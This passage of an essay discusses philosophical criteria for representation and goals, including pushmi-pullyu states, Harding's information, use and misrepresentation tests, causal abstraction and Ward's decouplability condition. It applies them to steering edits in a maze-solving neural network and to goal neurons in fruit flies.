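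Millikan's closest example to channel 55 is a honeybee that marks the location of nectar on an inner map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation. The activation in channel 55 could likewise mean both "cheese here" and "go here". Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the pursuit of cheese and had no other effect that Mini and colleagues noticed, as one would expect if the mark had only one use. Grietzer's main reason for calling the channels part of the mouse's motivation also fits, since he thinks different channels prompt the mouse to pursue cheese in slightly different conditions.

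If this is right, asking whether the edit changed a goal or a belief is a mistake, because hiding the cheese would remove the information and the instruction together. Training also put little pressure on the network to separate them. Only cheese ever earned a reward, so k never varied, and the tendency to approach cheese could be fixed in the weights without any activation that represents it.

Millikan mentions two more advanced abilities that would be evidence of separate beliefs and goals: storing information that has no immediate use, and representing a goal without yet knowing how to act on it. The mouse often ignores cheese that its network is still tracking, but this doesn't establish the first ability, because a signal can be an instruction even when it is overridden. For example, a chick that hears a food call and an alarm call together may run for cover, though the food call is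 still an instruction.

Finding a second use for the same mark would be stronger evidence against the pushmi-pullyu interpretation. The maze network has another output, which estimates future reward. If editing channel 55 also raised this estimate as the mouse approached the empty square, the network would be using the mark for prediction as well as movement. Finding a state that controlled how much the mouse sought cheese everywhere, while the cheese-tracking channels worked normally, would also count against the interpretation, because wanting cheese would then be separate from registering its location. The cheese vector is not such a state, because it works only near one location.

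The pushmi-pullyu label may apply too easily. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that adding Millikan's proposal to the standard theory of content based on functions makes every representation pushmi-pullyu. In the standard theory, each representation has a user whose function is to produce some effect. If a representation has directive content whenever it is supposed to make its user produce an effect, then all representations have directive content, including ordinary human beliefs. Calling channel 55 pushmi-pullyu would then reveal nothing special about simple networks. Artiga leaves open whether the proposal or the standard theory should change. Either way, experiments can still test whether a network uses one state to locate things and another to determine which of them it seeks.

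### Experiments that would separate goals from beliefs

Such an experiment needs an agent whose goal varies. Researchers could train one in mazes that contain both cheese and a key, where the colour of the border shows which one earns a reward. They would train probes to read the positions of both objects, then look for an edit that sends the agent to the key instead of the cheese without changing the decoded positions. Next, they would swap the two objects and keep the edit fixed. If the edit changed which object the agent seeks, the agent should follow the key to its new square. If the edit made the agent believe there was cheese on the key's old square, it should still go to that square.

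The probes would have to read activations that the edit does not directly overwrite, or their readings could change for trivial reasons. They could also pick up information that the network does not use. A behavioural test would avoid this problem. Suppose researchers train a mouse to approach cheese when the border is blue and avoid it when the border is red, then mark an empty square with an edit like the one to channel 55. If the edit creates a belief that the square contains cheese, the mouse should go there when the border is blue and avoid it when the border is red. If the edit only makes the square a destination, or creates a pushmi-pullyu state that always attracts, the mouse should go there in both cases.

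An agent that knows where everything is could still have a relevant false belief. The edit that sent the key-collecting agent to the green key seemed to change which object it sought, but it may have worked by making the network's state resemble a later stage of the game. That would be more like a false belief about the agent's progress, with the overall goal unchanged. The experiment with cheese and a key has the same weakness, because an edit might only make the agent misread the colour of the border. Researchers could reduce this risk by training the agent with several unrelated cues for each object. If a single edit overrides all of them, it is less likely to work by making the agent misread any one cue.

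The top-right vector would be easier to test because researchers could use the existing network. One commenter suggested looking for activations that correlate with how close the mouse can get to the corner. Researchers could train a probe for this at a later layer and then add the vector. If the probe's reading stayed the same while the mouse became more likely to head for the corner, that would suggest the vector had changed the mouse's priorities. If the probe instead indicated that the mouse could get closer to the corner, a false belief about the path would be a more likely explanation, although the vector might also have changed the priorities.

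The tests that require new training are unavoidably limited, because an agent that has to seek different things on different occasions, or sometimes avoid what it usually seeks, benefits much more from keeping its goals separate from its beliefs than the original mouse did. Finding them separate in such an agent would not show that they were separate in the mouse.

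## Harding's three tests: information, use and misrepresentation

Several of the experiments above pair a probe with an edit, because neither is convincing alone. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out a general standard for combining them. A network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can be wrong about it. Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as components of a theory of representation, not a strict definition. The examples come from language models and concern properties of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular.

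### Testing for information and use

Harding divides the network at some layer. The part before it turns the input into activations h, and the part after it turns h into an output. To test for information about a property Z, researchers use a probe. The quantity they are after is the mutual information between Z and h, which is how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

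Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z without the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is never smaller than H(Z | h), so a small error guarantees that h carries much information about Z.

To test whether the network uses information about Z, researchers remove it and see how the output changes. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract this information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An "ablate" edit must make every plausible, successful probe for Z less certain. As a control, it must also leave the readings of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the way that losing Z would predict, the network was using the information.

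Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" with "is" or "are", and a probe gives the subject a 98% chance of being singular, which is an uncertainty of 0.14 bits. A thorough ablation would lower that chance to 50%, an uncertainty of 1 bit, without changing the outputs of the probes for tense and sentence structure. If the model uses the information, its probabilities might go from 99% for "is" and 1% for "are" to about 50% each. A switch to 99% for "was" would also make the prediction worse, but it would not show that the model uses the subject's number. Harding would take this change as a sign that the edit had disturbed some other property.

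Real experiments can only approximate this, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and comparing the side effects of the edit with those of random edits of the same size.

### Correcting a mistaken state

The third condition addresses a problem for any account based only on information. In an example from *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, someone sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. If a mental state means whatever it carries information about, a state that responds to horses and to cows at night means "horse, or cow at night", so the person would have made no mistake.

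Harding tests for mistakes with a "correct" edit, which moves the probes' readings of Z towards the truth and again leaves other readings unchanged. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activations were misrepresenting Z. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the suspicion was probably right. If nothing changes, the error came from somewhere else.

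### How much redirection shows

"Correct" is a special case of Harding's "modify" edit, which moves the probes' readings towards any value the researcher chooses. An edit that redirects an agent is at best a modify edit. If the agent behaves as predicted from the new value, this is good evidence that the later layers respond to the state, so redirection is mainly relevant to use. It meets the full test for use only if the control condition also holds. For the edit to channel 55, researchers would have to check that probes for the walls and the mouse's position give the same readings before and after the edit.

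Redirecting an agent by editing its internal state is weak evidence that the state carries information about a goal. Pushing activations in some direction can change what the agent does even if, in ordinary runs, variation along that direction never tracks anything relevant. The maze experiment has separate evidence of information, because the cheese-tracking channels change when the cheese moves. To show misrepresentation as well, researchers could look for mazes where the mouse misses the cheese because the channels mark it in the wrong place, and test whether correcting the mark helps the mouse find it.

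Oddly, an agent can meet the information condition for a goal only if it pursues different goals on different inputs. If it has the same goal on every input, the entropy H(Z) is zero, so no activation can carry information about which goal it has. A mouse that only ever sought cheese could have that goal only in its weights.

### What could go wrong with a goal state

A goal cannot be false, so it is unclear how a state that represents a goal could misrepresent. The agent in the earlier example earns a reward for cheese when the border of the maze is blue and for a key when it is red. If the border is blue but the state that selects the target is set to "key", correcting it to "cheese" would earn the agent more reward, so the state passes Harding's test for misrepresentation. But the test treats the state as a description of what the task requires. Similarly, a waiter who mishears an order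 for salad and brings soup has a false belief about the order, but he carries out his intention to bring soup.

An unsatisfied goal differs from a false belief because the remedy is to change the world rather than the agent's state. Suppose the border is blue, the state is set to "cheese", and a wall blocks every route to the cheese. The correct edit would change nothing, yet the agent fails. This suggests replacing the third condition with a requirement that a goal state be able to stay in place while the agent fails to reach the target. A probe should continue to read "cheese" while the agent is shut out, and if the experimenter opens a gap in the wall, the agent should go through it without any further edit.

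Staying in place is too easy a test by itself. A steering wheel can stay turned to the left while the car is stuck against a kerb, and the car will turn left once it is free. The maze network also keeps tracking the cheese while the mouse walks past it to the corner. That could be an unsatisfied goal, or just a record of the cheese's location that has little influence on the mouse at that moment. It would be more convincing if the agent tried a second route when the first was blocked, because the same state would then produce different movements towards the same outcome, which is roughly what Ward means by decouplability. Unless something fixes which outcome the state is for, we can't say that the agent has failed.

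### Purpose and exclusive causal roles

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they say that a pattern of brain activity represents something. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, draw four criteria for such claims from philosophy. The activity must correlate with the thing it represents, help to cause behaviour related to that thing, play its causal role exclusively, and have a purpose that determines when it is mistaken. The first two criteria are close to Harding's information and use, and the purpose makes misrepresentation possible.

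Baker, Lansdell and Kording describe two approaches to purpose. On the backward-looking approach, as in Millikan's account, a part's purpose depends on its history. This gives an unclear answer for the maze mouse, because almost any state that helped it reach the cheese in training also helped it reach the corner. On the forward-looking approach, a system's goals are outcomes it would adjust its behaviour to secure in a wide range of circumstances, and a part's purpose is its contribution to them. Researchers can test for such goals by moving the cheese or blocking paths. The result would probably still be mixed, since the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Baker, Lansdell and Kording acknowledge that conflicting goals complicate this approach.

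Baker, Lansdell and Kording also require exclusivity, which Harding does not. If two groups of neurons work in parallel and either is enough to produce the behaviour, they argue, neither can be *the* representation. Activity could also be a relay, which passes a signal along without representing anything in particular. Removing a relay stops the behaviour just as removing a representation would. To tell relays from representations, they want researchers to propose a mechanism for the whole behaviour and say what distinctive part the activity plays in it.

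Redirection is weak evidence of exclusivity. Editing a relay can redirect an agent as well as editing the state whose signal the relay passes on, and a large edit to one of several redundant parts can also redirect it. Channel 55 shows that redirection doesn't require exclusivity, since editing the channel often redirected the mouse but zeroing it made little difference.

On a strict reading, channel 55 therefore doesn't represent the cheese's location. But Baker, Lansdell and Kording also allow the same representation to include other activity with a similar role, which seems a better way to treat redundancy. A shopping list is still a shopping list even if there is a second copy in the car. Exclusivity then mostly limits claims about where a representation is. The maze network's representation of the cheese would be spread over the 11 channels and whatever other mechanisms Mini and colleagues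 did not find.

### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction is a way to state a proposed mechanism precisely and test it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a network carries out a simple procedure only if researchers can match parts of the network to the procedure's variables. In their account, changing a part must affect the network as changing the matching variable affects the procedure. The matching matters because exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

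Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed procedure has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair match, B₂ is 1 if the second pair match, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer computes

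h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. So B₁ corresponds to whether h₁ equals h₂, and B₂ to whether h₃ equals h₄. To test the match for B₂, we can run the network on two inputs and copy h₃ and h₄ from run B into run A:

| | Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
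| Run A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Run B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Run A after the swap | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

After the swap, the network outputs "yes", as the procedure predicts. Both original runs gave "no", so the swap cannot have worked by copying run B's answer. A state that only pushed the output towards one answer would not produce this pattern across many pairs of runs.

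Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because they spread information over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task matched the procedure only after researchers rotated the space of activations, so that they could swap values along chosen directions instead of swapping individual units.

The method could also provide the edit for the cheese-and-key experiment. Researchers would record the activations that supposedly select the target while the agent seeks the key. They would then copy them into a run where the agent seeks cheese, in a maze with the key somewhere else. If the activations represent a goal rather than a stored destination, the agent should go to the key's new position.

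Swaps are less helpful for testing Harding's third condition, misrepresentation. Two inputs rarely differ in only one property. Harding adds that copying a state from another run corrects a mistake only if the state was accurate in that run, which is part of what the researchers are trying to find out. By Geiger and colleagues' looser standard, B₂ can misrepresent because setting it to 0 when the second pair match would make the network give a wrong answer. The edit that marks cheese on an empty square would then count as misrepresentation if it redirected the mouse, so the third condition would add almost nothing to the second. Looking for mistakes that the network makes without any interference is harder but tells us more.

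### Mappings that can match anything

Researchers who transform activations before swapping them have to decide which transformations to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction, any network matches any procedure for its task. Their proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order, and that the network performs the task. Roughly, the activations then contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated transformation can therefore compute the procedure's answer itself and choose activations that produce it, so researchers would credit the network with computation done by the transformation.

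In experiments, this happened even with networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed procedure has a variable for the order of the names. With a complex enough transformation, untrained language models with random weights matched the procedure after every swap. When transformations were limited to rotations, the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the quality of the match roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

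Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. Researchers can use even a strange mapping to control the network one variable at a time, and Geiger and colleagues think it is hard to ask for more if the aim is only to explain one fixed behaviour. But researchers usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child has learnt to compare pairs of shapes and faces by judging sameness, the child should also be able to compare arrows. A mapping that does not reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this kind of generalisation. Sutter and colleagues found that their own mappings had this weakness and did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This is another reason to fix the edit in advance in redirection experiments.

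A common reply to the theorem is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues themselves say this may be advisable when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this restriction is not a complete safeguard. They imagine a normal language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing in the network reads this neuron, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

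A swap can make the subject's gender seem to control the verb even though the model has no such rule. Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Their sum is −3 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". A swap along the diagonal between these directions changes both values equally until their sum matches the sum in the other run. Copying from "the woman" into "the man" therefore raises each value by 2, which takes number from −1 to +1, and the model continues "the man" with "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues found combinations like this in real language models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear transformations only slightly more flexible than rotations.

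A search for the direction that best redirects an agent could go wrong in the same way, by combining a direction that carries information about the target with one that only drives movement. The combined direction would pass both a probe and a redirection test without being a goal state. Harding's ablate edit should reveal the problem, because removing the information about gender while holding number fixed would leave the verb unchanged. The channel 55 experiment is less vulnerable than a trained search, since Mini and colleagues chose the cheese-tracking channels by how they responded to cheese and used the effect on the mouse only to tune the size of the edit.

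## Ward's test: one state, different behaviours, the same outcome

A state can carry information about a target and change where an agent goes, yet only push the agent in one direction. Ward proposes a test that would detect this. If a state represents an outcome, it should be able to bring about that outcome through different behaviours, depending on what the situation requires.

### What makes a state a representation

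Ward starts from the job description challenge, which the philosopher William Ramsey posed in 2007. Many theories of representation try to explain why a state means one thing and not another, such as "horse" and not "cow". Ramsey thought they also had to explain what a state does inside a system that makes it a representation at all. A good answer should fit everyday examples such as maps and books, and it should count neither too few states as representations nor too many. Ramsey worried mostly about counting too many. Some scientists take a state to represent whatever reliably activates it, but the immune system reliably reacts to infections, and few people would say that its job is to represent them.

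Nearly all of Ramsey's everyday examples describe the world. Ward puts the same challenge to states that direct behaviour, and looks for everyday examples of these too. A blueprint shows a builder where to build a wall, painted footprints in an airport body scanner show travellers where to stand, and markings on some flowers guide insects to the nectar.

The usual answers to Ramsey do not transfer well to these cases. One is that a representation tracks something in the environment, but an instruction may concern something that does not exist yet. Another is that a state represents a thing only if the state can occur when the thing is absent, as when someone imagines a bagel. But every cause comes before its effect, so even a nerve signal that triggers a muscle twitch meets this condition.

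### Why a heartbeat is only a trigger

Ward's main examples of triggers are the heart and the spinal motoneuron, a nerve cell that connects the spinal cord to a muscle. The heart's contractions make the blood carry oxygen and nutrients around the body, but the philosopher Carolyn Price remarked that it would be very unnatural to describe the heart as telling the blood to distribute them. Similarly, when a motoneuron fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but on Ward's view the firing only causes the contraction and does not represent a command to contract.

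A simple redirection experiment would work well on both the motoneuron and the heart. Someone who stimulated the motoneuron could predict the contraction very reliably, and someone who sped up the heart could predict a faster flow of blood. But each has only one way to produce its effect. The motoneuron can make the muscle contract only by releasing a chemical where it meets the muscle, and the heart can move blood only by squeezing.

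### The condition

Ward holds that a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to that outcome, and this contribution can be separated from any particular behaviour. One of her examples is a state of the premotor cortex, a brain area that helps to prepare movements. The state represents grasping if it leads a monkey to grasp an object in different ways, depending on where the monkey's hand starts and how slippery the object is.

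She requires different behaviours because the word "representation" ought to help explain something. If a state always produces the same movement, describing the cause and its effect is enough. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The intention explains why all of these end with the ingredient in the kitchen, which a list of separate causes and movements would not.

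Ward takes the idea of causal specificity from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, a cause is specific to an effect if fine-grained changes in the cause produce fine-grained changes in the effect. A thermostat's dial is specific to a room's temperature. The building's main power switch also affects the temperature, but only by cutting off or restoring the heating. Ward requires specificity in order to exclude states that merely make an outcome possible. For example, some states of the cerebellum help a person keep their balance while throwing a ball, but they also contribute to many other actions and do not represent throwing.

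Specific control without decouplability is not enough for representation. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, the angle of two spinning arms controls how far a valve opens. Small changes in the angle produce small changes in the valve's opening, but always through the same mechanical linkage, so Ward concludes that the angle does not represent the valve's opening.

Ward's specificity requirement is harder to apply to a state that is either on or off. She accepts that an animal could have a state that represents returning to its birthplace and sends it home whenever active. Such a state need not have any settings besides on and off. Her requirement is probably best understood as excluding general background conditions, rather than as requiring every state to have more than two settings.

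To pass Ward's test, a state only needs the capacity to produce the same outcome through different behaviours. Suppose a state in someone's brain has always produced grasping with the same finger movements, but would produce other movements if the person lost a finger or something blocked their arm. Ward counts this state as a representation even if the person never loses a finger. Researchers therefore cannot reject a state just because they have only seen it produce one behaviour. To test it, they have to hold the state fixed and put the agent in situations where its usual behaviour would fail.

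### Price's alternative

Carolyn Price, whom Ward discusses, also links goals to flexibility, but to a different kind of flexibility. On one reading of Price, a state can represent a goal only if the behaviour it produces has different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to keep the sun out of their eyes. The movement has no single function, so explaining it requires citing the person's goal at the time. The heart's contractions always have the same function, so they can be explained without a represented goal.

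Ward objects that Price's condition makes the system's internal workings irrelevant. A bacterium may use its flagellum, a whip-like tail, to escape danger, find food or move towards light. The function of the movement varies, so the condition implies that something in the bacterium represents a goal, however simple its internal workings are.

On another reading, Price also requires that different internal states produce the same movement on different occasions, and that the movement's function depends on which state produced it. These requirements avoid the bacterium problem but still exclude behaviour that always has the same function. Price says that an animal's system for navigating back to its birthplace has no goal that needs to be represented, because every journey has the same purpose. Ward disagrees, because if one state makes the animal swim when it is in water and fly when it is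 in the air, representing the birthplace as a destination would explain how it gets home either way.

Price and Ward agree about the honeybee's dance, which directs other bees to nectar, but for different reasons. Price's reason is that the same flying movement can take bees to different places, depending on the wind. Ward's is that one dance can get bees to the same place through different flying movements.

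On Price's view, whether the maze mouse needs to represent a goal depends on the function of its moves. If the function of all its moves is to get cheese, the mouse resembles the animal going home and doesn't need to represent a goal. If each run has the function of reaching a particular square, it resembles the bee. Researchers can apply Ward's condition without choosing between these descriptions, by holding a state fixed and checking whether the mouse reaches the same square by different moves.

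### Objections to Ward's condition

One objection is that almost any state passes the test if behaviours are divided finely enough. A motoneuron meets its muscle at several junctions, so someone could say it has several ways of making the muscle contract. A heart beating 80 times a minute could count as behaving differently from one beating 90 times.

Ward sketches two replies. The first is that what counts as a different behaviour could depend on what researchers are trying to explain, and they seldom care which junction released the chemical. The drawback is that a state might be a representation in one study and not in another. The second is that two behaviours could count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this reply may be circular or raise the same problem about how to divide things up. She also points out that theories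 of perception have a similar difficulty, because they need a criterion for when two views of an object count as different.

The maze makes part of this easier because the game has only five actions, and raising the probability of "up" from 0.80 to 0.81 does not create a new one. But it is still unclear whether going up two squares and going up three are different behaviours. The outcome can also be defined too broadly. If it is "somewhere in the upper right", a state that merely makes the mouse favour up and right will often produce it by different routes. Researchers should therefore define both the outcome and what counts as a different behaviour before they run the test.

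Another objection comes from philosophers who study signalling games, in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal that a receiver acts on. Following David Lewis, several of them treat a signal as an instruction if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and as a description if the response varies with the situation. This suggests that directive states should be closely tied to behaviour, whereas Ward wants them to be separable from it.

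Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. If tight coupling were enough for representation, each heartbeat would be an instruction to the blood. She also thinks the two views may be compatible if a directive state is tied to an outcome rather than a movement. For example, a bee dance can be tightly coupled to arrival at one patch of flowers even though the flight there varies with the wind.

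The third complaint is that Ward's condition would exclude much of what neuroscientists and psychologists call representation, including many motor commands. Ward accepts this and thinks it is an advantage, since surveys suggest that scientists are often unsure when to apply the word. Rupert (2018) criticises the job description challenge in *Representation and mental representation* and, according to Ward, argues that a scientific idea of representation need not match the everyday one. This disagreement about the word matters little for the maze edits, because researchers can measure whether an edit keeps producing the same outcome when the route changes.

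The condition may also be too easy to meet, a problem that matters more for neural networks. Painting cheese onto a square in the mouse's picture of the maze often brings the mouse to that square, by whatever moves the walls require. Setting the network's earliest activations as if the cheese were there would have the same effect. These activations would seem to meet Ward's condition, though they are much closer to perception than to a goal. The flexibility comes from later layers that compute where to go, and almost any state that gives those layers a location can produce flexible behaviour.

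### Goals that combine

Abel and Ho add that goals combine with one another and with knowledge, though they do not offer this as a strict definition. Someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury will still go on practice runs but lengthen them gradually. If they learn that regular stretching helps prevent injury, they will start to stretch.

Combining goals is different from combining the behaviours that each goal would produce. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat may want a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, or the big piece and a small pink piece. Each goal has a different best route, and averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big piece. If the rat combined the goals first, it would plan a route that collected all three pieces.

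This suggests testing edits by applying two at once. If they only push the agent's movements, their effects should average or cancel out. If they set goals, the agent should sometimes do something sensible that neither edit would produce alone. Turner used the cheese and top-right vectors together, but this is only weak evidence of combined goals. He subtracted one and added the other, so the mouse never had to work out how to reach both targets.

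A better test would be to mark two empty squares in channel 55 and check whether the mouse goes to the one that takes fewer steps to reach. It would be unfair to expect the mouse to visit both, because the network has no memory and could not keep track of which square it had already visited.

### Outcomes that lose their value

Animal researchers often use devaluation to test whether an action depends on its outcome. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The researchers gave them 45 minutes of access to the flavour they had earned before one test, and to a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. If the pressing had been a habit, it should have continued at the same rate.

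The lever gives no reward during the test, because an animal that received the reward could discover that it no longer enjoyed it and stop pressing for that reason. As *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* explains, leaving out the reward ensures that rats rely on what they already represent about each action's outcome and its value. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* similarly distinguishes goal-directed actions, which animals perform with a representation of the goal in memory, from habits, which they perform without one.

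A negative result is harder to interpret. In *Stimulus control of habits*, the psychologists K. M. Turner (not the Turner who worked on the maze agent) and Balleine (2023) point out that tests like devaluation can confirm goal-directed control, but researchers had no comparable test to confirm a habit. They argue that researchers also need to show that a particular stimulus controls the response. In their experiment, rats learned to give a different response to each of two stimuli for the same reward. The responses were specific to the stimuli and did not change when the reward lost its value.

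Devaluation and Ward's condition can give different results. Abel and Ho mention an experiment in which researchers move the water in a maze and see whether a rat stops going to the old place. Suppose a rat keeps going there, and finds another way whenever its usual route is blocked. Some state in the rat gets it to that place through different behaviours, so the state could meet Ward's condition for "being at the old place". Meeting that condition would not show that the rat's running is aimed at getting water. Using both tests helps to identify which outcome a state represents.

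Researchers cannot run a devaluation test on the existing maze mouse because nothing in its network corresponds to being full. They would need to train an agent with an input that shows what the cheese is currently worth, such as the coloured border proposed earlier.

### Changing the start and the walls

Researchers can apply Ward's condition to the existing mouse by holding an edit fixed while they change the starting square and the walls. For example, a maze might have nine squares, with columns a to c and rows 1 to 3, numbered from the bottom. The edit targets b3, in the middle of the top row. From a1, the passage goes up to a3, right to b3, down to b2 and right to c2, where it splits. One branch goes up to a dead end at c3, and the other goes down to c1 and then left to b1.

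The table compares two things the edit might do. It might create a state that represents being at b3, in an agent that is good at finding its way, or it might trigger a fixed routine of going up as far as possible and then right as far as possible. For the last trial, the experimenter closes the opening between a3 and b3 and makes a new one between a1 and b1.

| Start | Walls | Moves with a goal state for b3 | Moves with the trigger | Where the trigger leads |
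|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Original | Up, up, right | Up, up, right | b3 |
| c1 | Original | Up, left, up | Up, up | c3 |
| c3 | Original | Down, left, up | None | c3 |
| b1 | Original | Right, up, left, up | Right | c1 |
| a1 | Changed | Right, right, up, left, up | Up, up | a3 |

From a1 in the original maze, the two states produce identical moves, so an experimenter who tested only that start would record a success with either one. In the other four trials, only the goal state gets the agent to b3. A fly that keeps to a heading allows a similar comparison, because whether it has to turn left or right depends on which way it is facing.

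Some states fall between these two. Suppose an edit makes the mouse take any available step that reduces its straight-line distance to b3, choosing at random if there are several. In the original maze, the mouse would always reach b3 from a1. From c1 it would sometimes get there by going up, left and up, but it could also get stuck at b1 or c3. In the other three trials it would always get stuck. This state seems to meet Ward's condition, which leaves open how many behaviours are enough and how often they must succeed. Reporting the success rate for each start and each arrangement of walls would be more informative than a pass or a fail.

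The test is good at ruling out triggers, but like the redirection criterion, it cannot distinguish a changed goal from a changed belief about where the cheese is.

### What the maze experiments already show

The heatmaps for channel 55 cover part of this test, since the walls vary from maze to maze. But Mini and colleagues scored only paths from the usual start at the bottom left. Their averages also combine all the targets, so they do not show how consistently an edit for one square works when the walls change.

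Their score is also limited as a test of Ward's condition because it counts only the moves that lead to the target. If the mouse walks through the target square and carries on towards the top-right corner, it gets the same score as if it had stayed. A high score for a square on the mouse's usual route may mean only that the mouse passes through it.

Starting the mouse beyond the target would help. If the target is halfway along the usual route and the mouse starts near the top-right corner, it has to move away from a place that normally attracts it to reach the target. A stronger push along the usual route could not make it do this. Starting the mouse in a side passage would also help, because it would have to leave the passage before joining the path that Mini and colleagues scored.

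There is more evidence from other starting squares for the steering vectors. Mini and colleagues kept the edit fixed, ran the network with the mouse on each open square in turn, and drew an arrow there to summarise the action probabilities. The arrow's horizontal component is the probability of going right minus the probability of going left, and its vertical component is up minus down. Since the network has no memory, following the arrows shows roughly where the mouse would tend to go from any start. In their example for the top-right vector, the mouse stops short of the corner without the edit and reaches it with the edit.

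Turner shows more of these diagrams, with mixed results. A top-right vector from one maze made the mouse head for the corner in another maze with different walls, as a goal state would. In a third maze, the mouse did not quite reach the corner, and Turner describes the effect as more like "go up and then right", which is close to the trigger in the table. When he added the vector at 20 times its normal strength in one maze, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left at every square, which is roughly a single direction and leads away from the corner.

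The same vector can therefore look like a goal or a trigger, depending on the maze and the strength of the edit. The top-right corner is also a poor target for telling the two apart. It is above and to the right of almost every other square, so a mouse that just favoured those directions would often make the correct moves. Squares where the route to the corner begins with a step down or to the left are the most informative, but neither Turner nor Mini and colleagues report results for them separately.

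## Goal-direction neurons in the fly brain

Hot, hungry fruit flies often pick a direction, seemingly at random, and keep walking that way for minutes or hours. They stay on course by using a distant cue such as the sun. Some cells in the fly's brain encode the direction it is facing and others encode the direction it is trying to go, so researchers can change one signal without changing the other. That is much harder in the maze network, where the same channels may both register the cheese and draw the mouse toward it.

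### Telling the goal from the heading

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, held each fly in place on a small floating ball, which turned as the fly walked. A screen around the fly showed a vertical bar that moved when the fly turned, just as the sun would appear to move. The flies' neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, so the researchers could watch the neurons' activity through a microscope.

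Researchers recorded from two groups of cells. EPG neurons act as a compass. At any moment one patch is much more active than the rest, and this patch, or "bump", shifts as the fly turns. FC2 neurons, in a region called the fan-shaped body, also have a bump whose position corresponds to a direction in the world. When a fly walks steadily along its chosen course, both bumps stay still, so either could represent the heading or the goal.

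To separate the two, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar by 90° and held it there for two seconds, as if someone had spun the fly round. The EPG bump moved by about 90°, but on average the FC2 bump stayed where it was. The flies then turned back to their old course.

The EPG results come from 14 trials in five flies, and the FC2 results come from 17 trials in seven flies. Mussells Pires and colleagues excluded 93% of trials, mainly to keep only those in which the fly clearly went back to its old heading. This is reasonable, because a fly that doesn't go back may have changed its goal, but it leaves little data. When they relaxed the criteria to include 59% of trials, the results were generally the same.

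### How the fly works out which way to turn

A third group, the 24 PFL3 neurons, receives both signals. Half of them send their output to the left side of a steering region and half to the right. If the right side is more active, the fly tends to turn right. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled the firing rate r of each PFL3 neuron as

r = f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

H is the fly's heading and G is its goal direction. H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal direction that excite this neuron most, d is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input (estimated at 0.63), and f is a curve that converts the total input into a firing rate. The model accounted for 95% of the variation in average firing rates, but only about 30% of the variation from one fiftieth of a second to the next.

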